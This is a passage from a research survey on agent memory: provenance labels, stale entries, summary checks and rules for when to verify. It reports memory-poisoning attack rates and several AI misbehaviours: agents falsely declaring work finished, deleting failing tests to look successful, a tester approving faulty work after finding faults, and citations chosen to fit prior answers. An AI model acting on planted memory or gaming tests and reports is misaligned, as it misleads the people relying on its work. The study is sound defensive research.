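In the older systems, the program that drew an inference also supplied the justification. An agent's notes are ordinary sentences, so a person or a model has to work out which notes depend on which others. In PACMI's tests, annotators supplied these links, and extracting them from the text remains future work. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the reasons from conversations, but it has access to only part of the memory.

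*TRACE* (2026) first proposes many pairs of entries in which the later may invalidate the earlier, then checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a traveller's confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but talking about trains doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary. Both steps rely on a model's judgement, so the system can miss dependencies. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) notes that wrong judgements can also cause unnecessary revisions.

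An incomplete record could still be useful if it marks its gaps. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests separating verified support from loose associations and unknown dependencies. After a source is retracted, an agent could then withdraw the entries verified to rest on it and recheck those whose link to it is loose or unknown.

### Lessons linked to the runs behind them

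WikiTrace, a system by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, leaves the judgement to the agent that is about to use an entry. It stores lessons from past runs and works like this:

1. A model reads the log of one past run, knowing only whether the run succeeded. It writes an account of the likely reasons and up to three lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies.
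2. The software saves each lesson as a separate file, with links to the account and to the unchanged raw log.
3. On a new task, the agent sees all the lessons and a list of the three past runs with the most similar tasks.
4. Its instructions tell it to open the source run if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. They tell it to look again whenever an action fails.

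To see why memory does harm, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The failures came from three published memory systems, WikiTrace, and a version of WikiTrace that had the lessons but no source runs. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one and judged what had gone wrong.

| Cause of the failure | All five systems | Lessons alone | WikiTrace |
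|---|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| The lesson was sound but didn't cover the task | 41 | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misread or stretched a sound lesson | 45 | 2 | 6 |
| The agent passed over a better lesson | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 355 | 62 | 46 |

In 52% of the failures, the agent had followed something in its memory, and in 20% that item was wrong. One wrong rule came from ExpeL, a published system that keeps no links to past runs. The task was to look at an object under a lamp in ALFWorld's simulated house. According to the rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was nearby, "either on the surface or in your hand". The agent switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task done and failed. The rule contradicted the log of a run that a model had drawn it from. In that run, the lamp had been on for several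 turns with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on housework, school science, Minecraft crafting, app tasks and retail customer service, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent. The last column shows how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. For the agent without memory, the figure comes from running it again.

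| Memory | Average score | Failed tasks it usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to source runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The three published systems averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. With another model, GLM-5.3-flash, links raised the average on three sets of tasks from 90.9 to 92.7.

Most of the improvement over no memory therefore came from the lessons, and the links added a few points. Lee and colleagues credit those points to access to the source runs, but the version without links also lacked the instruction to check. On the simulated-world tasks, WikiTrace did better than that version even in runs where the agent opened no source. In those runs the agent also reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instruction may have made it more selective.

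Access to sources does seem to have helped when something went wrong. The agent opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. When it opened them after a problem, such as a failed action or a lesson it doubted, WikiTrace's lead over lessons alone was 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent looked up a specific fact after a blocked attempt. However, the agent chose when to look, so these groups of runs may differ in other ways.

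In one Minecraft task, two lessons conflicted. One, from a failed run, wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that the other recommended. The agent whose lessons linked to the runs they came from opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. The agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong one and failed.

### The same claim from two sources

A source can matter even when nobody doubts the claim. In AuthMem-Bench, Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations that differ only in who makes a claim. In one pair, a customer asks about a cancellation policy. In the first version, the customer adds "My home city is Asterhaven". In the second, only a third-party report returned by the policy lookup says the customer lives there. A later task needs the city, and the agent may use it only if it came from the customer. A memory that keeps only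 "The user's home city is Asterhaven" doesn't show whether it did.

The table shows how often seven models, on average, acted when the source didn't permit it, and how often they acted correctly when it did.

| What the agent read | Unauthorised actions | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, plus a separate label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
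| The claim with its source, plus the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the agents acted about as often in the forbidden cases as in the permitted ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the sentence helped only a little. The label worked much better, probably because it came with an explanation of what each kind of entry could authorise. An agent that read "a third-party report says" had to work that out for itself. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, with an unauthorised action rate of 33.1% when it had the bare claim with the label.

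Each entry also needs a label based on its own source. When Zhan and colleagues gave every entry the label of the least trusted source in the whole conversation, unauthorised and correct actions both fell to 5.1%.

### Labels from software and labels from a model

In that comparison, the researchers supplied correct labels. A working system has to produce its own, and some parts of a provenance record are much easier to automate than others:

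| Field | What software can record | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether a message came from the user, the agent or a tool | Whom the message was quoting |
| Time | When the message arrived | When the event it mentions took place |
| Kind | Whether the message was a tool result | Whether the entry adds an inference or a plan |
| Evidence | An exact link to a message | Which message establishes the entry |
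| Dependencies | Everything the agent had in view | Which of it the agent used |

Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that established the claim in each stored entry. Ordinary software then looked up who had sent that message and assigned the label, so the model never decided how much authority an entry had. The labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 entries. In the complete system, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and correct actions stayed almost the same (139 and 140 of 350).

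The labels could not restore claims that the memory had omitted, which is one reason correct actions stayed so rare. They also cover only what is permitted, not whether a claim is true. The test's policy gave every tool result the least trusted label, which makes sense for a stranger's report inside a web page but not for the shop's stock count.

Models make more serious mistakes when they have to name a source themselves. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied models that answer questions from supplied passages and cite them. They replaced a fact in the passages with a false one and asked again, to see whether the answer changed to match. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the model's training rather than the passages. The usual check, which tests whether the cited passage supports the claim, did no better than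 chance at finding these claims. A model that already has an answer picks a citation that agrees with it, so the citation looks correct. In a truth maintenance system, such a citation would create a false dependency.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tested whether twelve models could follow a chain of sources. Four labelled every source correctly. Others marked relayed reports as first-hand testimony, while small open models marked nearly everything as hearsay.

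Dependencies are the hardest field to fill in, whether software or a model does it. Software can log everything an agent read before it wrote an entry, but *MemShift* (2026) found that such a list only approximates what the entry depends on. If the agent read 40 notes and used two, withdrawing any one of the 40 would put the entry in doubt. A model can list the two it used, but it may omit one.

### When the agent ignores the label

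A correct label doesn't help if the agent acts on the entry anyway, as some models did with Kwon's "unverified" labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested this with false items that an attacker had planted in memory. When the models could see each item's source but nothing stopped them from using it, attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on four models, 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama. In 566 cases, three of the four models with the lowest rates never acted on the basis of an untrusted entry alone.

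Whether a label works depends on the model, which helps explain why earlier studies of labels had conflicting results. An operator can't know in advance how a new model will respond to labels, so *Ask, Forget, Repair* argues that software should enforce the rule. With enforcement, no planted item succeeded on five of the six models. On the three models that already followed labels, enforcement changed the attack rate by at most about one percentage point, so it mainly protects against a bad choice of model or a bad update.

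Enforcement that refers doubtful actions to a person is only as reliable as that person's answers. When the user approved half of the requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time, because Llama proposed the planted value every time.

A small pilot in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from labelled records, but only 32 after the researchers added five contradictory summaries, even though the labels still showed which texts were summaries. When software removed the summaries before the model saw them, it again answered 45 correctly. The model was weak at this task to begin with. It got 19 questions wrong without the summaries, and on half of the questions its judgement often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

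### Broken links, old sources and cost

A link can be lost when a model rewrites the memory. Labelled fields like Kwon's make this less likely, but software can protect links better by keeping them out of the text that the model edits. Merging is harder, because an entry that combines three others needs the sources of all three. WikiTrace avoids the problem by never merging or rewriting its lessons, but its memory then contains duplicates and contradictions that the agent has to sort out on every task. The evidence must also be kept. If the shop's software deletes Monday's log to save space, no one can check the reference to line 12.

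An entry with an intact link can still be false. The shop's note of 81 cites the correct stock tool and log line but misquotes the number. A reader who sees "observed" and doesn't open the log may trust the 81 more because of that label. The misused citations that Greenberg traced had a similar effect.

A stale entry can pass even a careful check of its source, as with the old tube price and the expired permissions in EAL-Bench. The date shows how old the information is, but not whether it has changed since. A truth maintenance system would withdraw everything that depended on the old price, but only after someone entered the new one.

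Finally, recording sources adds expense and gives the agent more to read. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without links. The increase was modest because the agent didn't open the raw logs in most runs. But WikiTrace puts every lesson into the agent's first message, and its memory came from at most 54 practice tasks per benchmark. An agent that works for years would have too many lessons to read at once and would have to search for the relevant ones, a problem Lee and colleagues leave unsolved.

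## Checking notes against the world

Even if an agent knows an entry's provenance, the entry may be out of date, as the bicycle shop's old tube price was. The agent also needs reconciliation, which means comparing the entry with the current state of the world and correcting it if the two differ.

An agent can check its notes at several moments, and each catches different faults:

| When | A check in the shop | What it can catch | What it misses |
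|---|---|---|---|
| On writing | Compare the new note with the stock tool's output | The 81 copied from an 18 | Anything that changes later |
| On compaction | Compare the summary with what the agent does next | A lost fact that the agent needs soon | A lost fact that it needs much later |
| On reading | Look up the price again | A price rise since Monday | Notes that the agent doesn't read |
| Before a costly action | Count the tubes before a large order | Errors that affect the order | Errors behind many small actions |
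| At fixed intervals | Count the shelf every Sunday | Errors that no single task exposes | Changes since Sunday |

### When new information arrives

When an agent stores new information, it can also correct old entries that no longer fit. This is easy if a user announces that they have left Seattle. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested the harder case in which nobody mentions the old fact. For example, a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, spread through up to 150,000 tokens of conversation, and asks for three things in each:

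- an answer about the old fact itself, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- help that wrongly assumes it is still true, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
- help that depends on it without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for this week

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When the new remark concerned the same fact, such as a new lease in another city, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false assumption only 30% of the time. When it had to work out the change from a different fact, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69% and 14%. A model can therefore answer correctly when asked directly about a change and still act on the outdated memory.

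Some scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. The newest models tested date from March 2026, so current ones may do better.

Most of the memory products scored below 10%. LightMem did best, with 17.8%, but its records show that it rarely updated old entries. When new evidence arrived, it found the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but judged only 3.3% of these entries to need an update, so the memory kept both the old and new versions.

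Chao and colleagues built a prototype that makes this decision explicitly. After each session, a model looks for old entries that the new information might affect, even indirectly, and marks each one as current, stale, replaced or unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Nearly all of the prototype's advantage over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions. It scored 32% and 43% on the requests that never mentioned the old fact, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

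### Checking a summary before the agent adopts it

Once a summary has replaced the history, you can no longer detect errors in the summary from the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the instruction in its summary was to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed the summary at every step, and the code broke.

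Their system, Slipstream, delays the switch to the summary:

1. When the conversation reaches the limit, a model starts writing the summary while the agent carries on with the full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge model compares the summary with those steps. It gives one score for whether the summary supports the same plan and another for whether it contains the facts that the steps relied on.
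4. If the average is at least 7 out of 10, the agent switches to the summary, with the latest steps added word for word. Otherwise the software first repairs the summary, using the judge's diagnosis.

The extra steps are useful evidence because the agent took them without seeing the summary. The table shows the share of tasks solved. Each range covers three limits on conversation length.

| Agent and task | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
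|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, coding | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, web research | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, web research | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

Slipstream also cut the time per task by 11% to 40%, because the agent didn't have to wait for its summaries. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that wrote summaries in parallel but adopted them all unchecked, though only with the smaller model on coding. It was about as fast as Slipstream but hardly more accurate than ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Slipstream kept most of that gain even when the judge had only two or three billion parameters.

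A few steps are usually enough to expose an error. In web research, 97% of the errors that changed the agent's behaviour did so at the first step. In coding, 60% did so at the first step and 88% by the third. But a restriction like Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything without approval might not matter until long after the check. Averaging the two scores also lets some bad summaries through. A summary with 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts passes with an average of 7, although the judge's instructions define a 4 as missing some key information. The judge compares the summary with the agent's own steps, so it can't catch a false belief that appears in both.

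### When nothing announces the change

All the checks so far depend on information that has already reached the agent. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) studies changes that the agent never hears about. For example, an assistant pays back a friend by phone number and saves the friend's payment account. The number later passes to a stranger, and the assistant pays that stranger the next time it uses its note.

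Ren and Zhang had agents repeat each of 700 tasks in AppWorld six times. After the third attempt, they changed the database record that the answer depended on. An agent that reused its notes without checking succeeded 83.4% of the time before the change and 18.4% afterwards. It also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person. After the change, an agent with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time and made one such mistake.

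Their alternative stores each answer with the database queries that establish it and the results those queries returned. When the agent wants to reuse the answer, ordinary software runs the queries again. If the results match, the agent uses the answer. Otherwise, it solves the task from scratch. With this method, the success rate fell only from 80.7% to 70.6%, the agent acted on the wrong target once, and each success cost about a quarter less than without memory. When the researchers changed only records that didn't affect the answer, the checks never wrongly rejected a stored answer.

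The drop to 18.4% doesn't measure how often notes go stale in practice, because the researchers deliberately changed what mattered in every task. People had also written the queries in advance for these kinds of task. In a comparison on a smaller sample, success after the change was 69.3% when a model wrote the queries. To confirm which item in a long list ranked highest, some queries checked only the previous top few, so they could miss an item that had risen from further down.

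When a check finds a wrong entry, the conclusions that depend on it need checking too. When Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a source fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, accuracy on the affected questions was 90.7%, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion (*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*). Dependencies are hard to record, so their other result is encouraging. When a model linked each conclusion only to the entries that really supported it, following the links reached as few as half of the entries downstream of a correction, but 95% to 100% of those that had become wrong. Some downstream entries stay correct because, for example, a conclusion that needs either A or B still holds without A if B is true. However, real notes rarely have such clear logical rules.

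### Which notes agents choose to check

An agent that can't check everything has to choose what to check, and it may choose badly. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave six models six notes each and let each model look up the sources of two. One note recorded that a discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this finding, and a model that looked up the note's source would have found that record.

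The models looked up the note's source about 20% of the time, and in 77.3% of cases they followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki removed the ban and the bad result from the note's wording, they looked up the source 67% of the time. So agents are less likely to check a note that sounds settled, such as the delivery agent's note that the bridge is closed, even when checking would correct it.

The models accepted the correction once they saw it. When the software used one of the two lookups for this note, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This required knowing which note was out of date. In a related test, a general sentence advising the models to prefer checking notes that state a limit on something they might do worked about as well. That advice suited the test because the stale note was a ban, and it might do little for a shop whose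 stale notes are prices. Showing the date of each note's latest source record did not noticeably change what the models checked.

### A rule for when to check

An agent should check a note before acting on it if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the note is wrong, L is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c is the cost of the check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use the example of a stored shipping address. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of the bicycle shop's customers has moved, and that asking the customer costs €0.50 in time and bother.

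- If the agent wants to post a €2 catalogue, the expected loss is 0.10 × €2 = €0.20. It should post the catalogue without asking.
- If it wants to ship a €1,500 bicycle, the expected loss is 0.10 × €1,500 = €150. It should ask first.

The note, its age and its source are the same in both cases, so an agent couldn't decide whether to check the note using only what is recorded about it.

The rule assumes that the check is always right and that a wrong address is easy to put right. Wang and colleagues drop both assumptions and let the agent decline to act. Suppose the agent looks the address up in a directory that is right 90% of the time, again for €0.50, and that it can hand an order to a person for €5. Their formulas then give:

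| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under about €16 | Ship without checking |
| €16 to €360 | Check, then ship if the directory agrees |
| Over €360 | Hand the order to a person without checking |

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agent does, which is why the agent should not check the directory in the last row. Even if the address matches the directory, there is still a 1.2% chance that it is wrong. For the bicycle, that is an expected loss of about €18, which is more than the €5 cost of handing the order to a person. The agent should therefore hand over the order whatever the directory shows.

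p is hard to estimate in practice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, raw confidence was off by about 32 percentage points on average, and adjusting it using past cases reduced the error to 8 points. In their main test, a system based on these ideas approved no harmful actions and spent 33.9% less on checks than an equally safe fixed policy, but it let an action go ahead in only 44% of cases. In a second test, in AppWorld, it approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases, compared with 18.9% when the agent always went ahead, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

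### Checks at fixed intervals

The rule can leave a false note in place for years if the agent applies it to one action at a time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the delivery agent's bridge has reopened, the detour adds six minutes, and looking up the bridge's status takes one minute. The expected loss for a single trip is 0.6 minutes, so the agent shouldn't check. Over the next 20 trips the expected loss is 12 minutes, so one lookup is clearly worthwhile. Regular checks make sense for notes that the agent uses often, even if an error in them does little harm each time.

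The simplest check gives every note an expiry date. An agent using it discards notes that are still true and trusts false ones until they expire. When Ren and Zhang changed the world several times at random, an extended version of their live checks had a success rate 19 points higher than fixed expiry times and cost 40% to 48% less.

Some scheduled reviews use only the agent's own records. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and memory and tidies the memory. Like periodic rebuilding, this could correct a miscopied number, but it can't reveal a price rise that doesn't appear in any past session.

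### Tests and version history

Coding agents can check much of what they need to know on the computer they are working on. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that built a web app over many sessions. Late in a project, a new session would see that earlier ones had made progress and declare the job done. To prevent this, Anthropic had the first session list more than 200 features, with steps for testing each one, and mark every feature as failing. Later sessions read a progress file and the history in Git, a program that saves successive versions of the code.

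An agent's progress file can be wrong, like any other record it writes itself. Git shows which lines changed, so the agent can compare a note such as "fixed the login" with the actual edit, but only a test can show whether the login works. Anthropic's guide to prompting its Claude 4 models recommends running a basic test of the whole program before starting new features. It also suggests warning the model that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", presumably because deleting a failing test is an easy way to make the results look good.

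The feature list can also go out of date, because "passing" records the result of a past test and a later edit can break the feature. A summary of Anthropic's post, under the same title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that agents tested features by operating a web browser as a person would. These tests missed faults in some pop-up windows because the testing tool couldn't detect those windows.

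In a 2026 follow-up, an engineer at Anthropic gave the testing to a separate agent that clicked through the running app. An agent working alone had built a program for making video games that looked finished, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and a tester added, the games worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The tester needed several rounds of adjustment because at first it would find real faults and then reason its way to approving the work anyway. With a newer model, the tester was no longer worth its cost on easier tasks. This fits the cost rule, since a better builder is less likely to make errors.

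Software is unusually easy to check. A test usually gives a clear yes or no, takes little effort, and can run repeatedly without changing the program. But if the shop's notes record that the supplier would accept a 5% discount, the agent can only really check by asking for one, which affects the negotiation and can't be taken back. The agent also can't look up the shop's reputation in any one place. Reviews come from the few customers who bother to write them, and the effects of a bad week may take months to appear. Even in software, the engineer found no yes-or-no test for whether a design looks good.

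### Rules that don't run themselves

On 25 May 2026, the organisers of the AI Village asked its agents to spend the day improving their memory. According to the model-written summary on AI Digest's page, Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to look for its own earlier messages first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", and that it needed to turn them into steps it takes at fixed points.

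GPT-5.5 then wrote a script called pre_send_chat.py, which blocks duplicate messages by requiring a four-field note before each message. Opus 4.7 moved its seven most important rules into a file that it would read every session. It also wrote tests to check whether it could find its stored notes, and these exposed some real defects.

The organisers had told the agents that they couldn't change the software that runs them. GPT-5.5's script therefore probably can't intercept a message, and works only if the agent remembers to run it. The agent presumably also fills in the four fields itself, so it could complete them without looking anything up. A check inside the sending tool would at least run every time. The page doesn't report whether duplicate messages became rarer.

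By the end of the day, a program written by Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 118 memory items in ten repositories. According to the summary, the agents spent enormous effort on building memory instead of using it for work. That criticism is a little harsh, since memory was the day's assignment, but keeping that many items up to date does take work. Even with the new systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" that was almost certainly an ordinary disk problem.

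### What a check can't settle

An agent can't always check a fact when it needs it. The shop's agent can ask the cycling club whether it still wants its 15 tubes on Friday, but it can't find out whether the club will change its mind on Thursday. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases, in which the agent has to accept the risk, decline, or leave the decision to a person.

Other checks seem independent but consult a copy of the same note. This happens when an agent asks a second agent that read the stock count in a shared file. Ren and Zhang point out that software that searches a memory for contradictions will also miss a silent change, because the change never entered the memory. Even a live database can be a copy. If the shop's stock tool calculates its count from recorded sales and deliveries, it will repeat any mistake in those records, and someone will have to count the items on the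 shelf to find it.

A record of a check doesn't prove that the check took place. "Stock checked: 81" reads the same whether the agent called the tool or only meant to, and a later session that trusts the entry may skip its own check. The software running the agent can prevent this by writing such entries itself, so that "18 tubes, stock tool, Tuesday, 9:02" appears in the memory only if the tool ran and returned 18.
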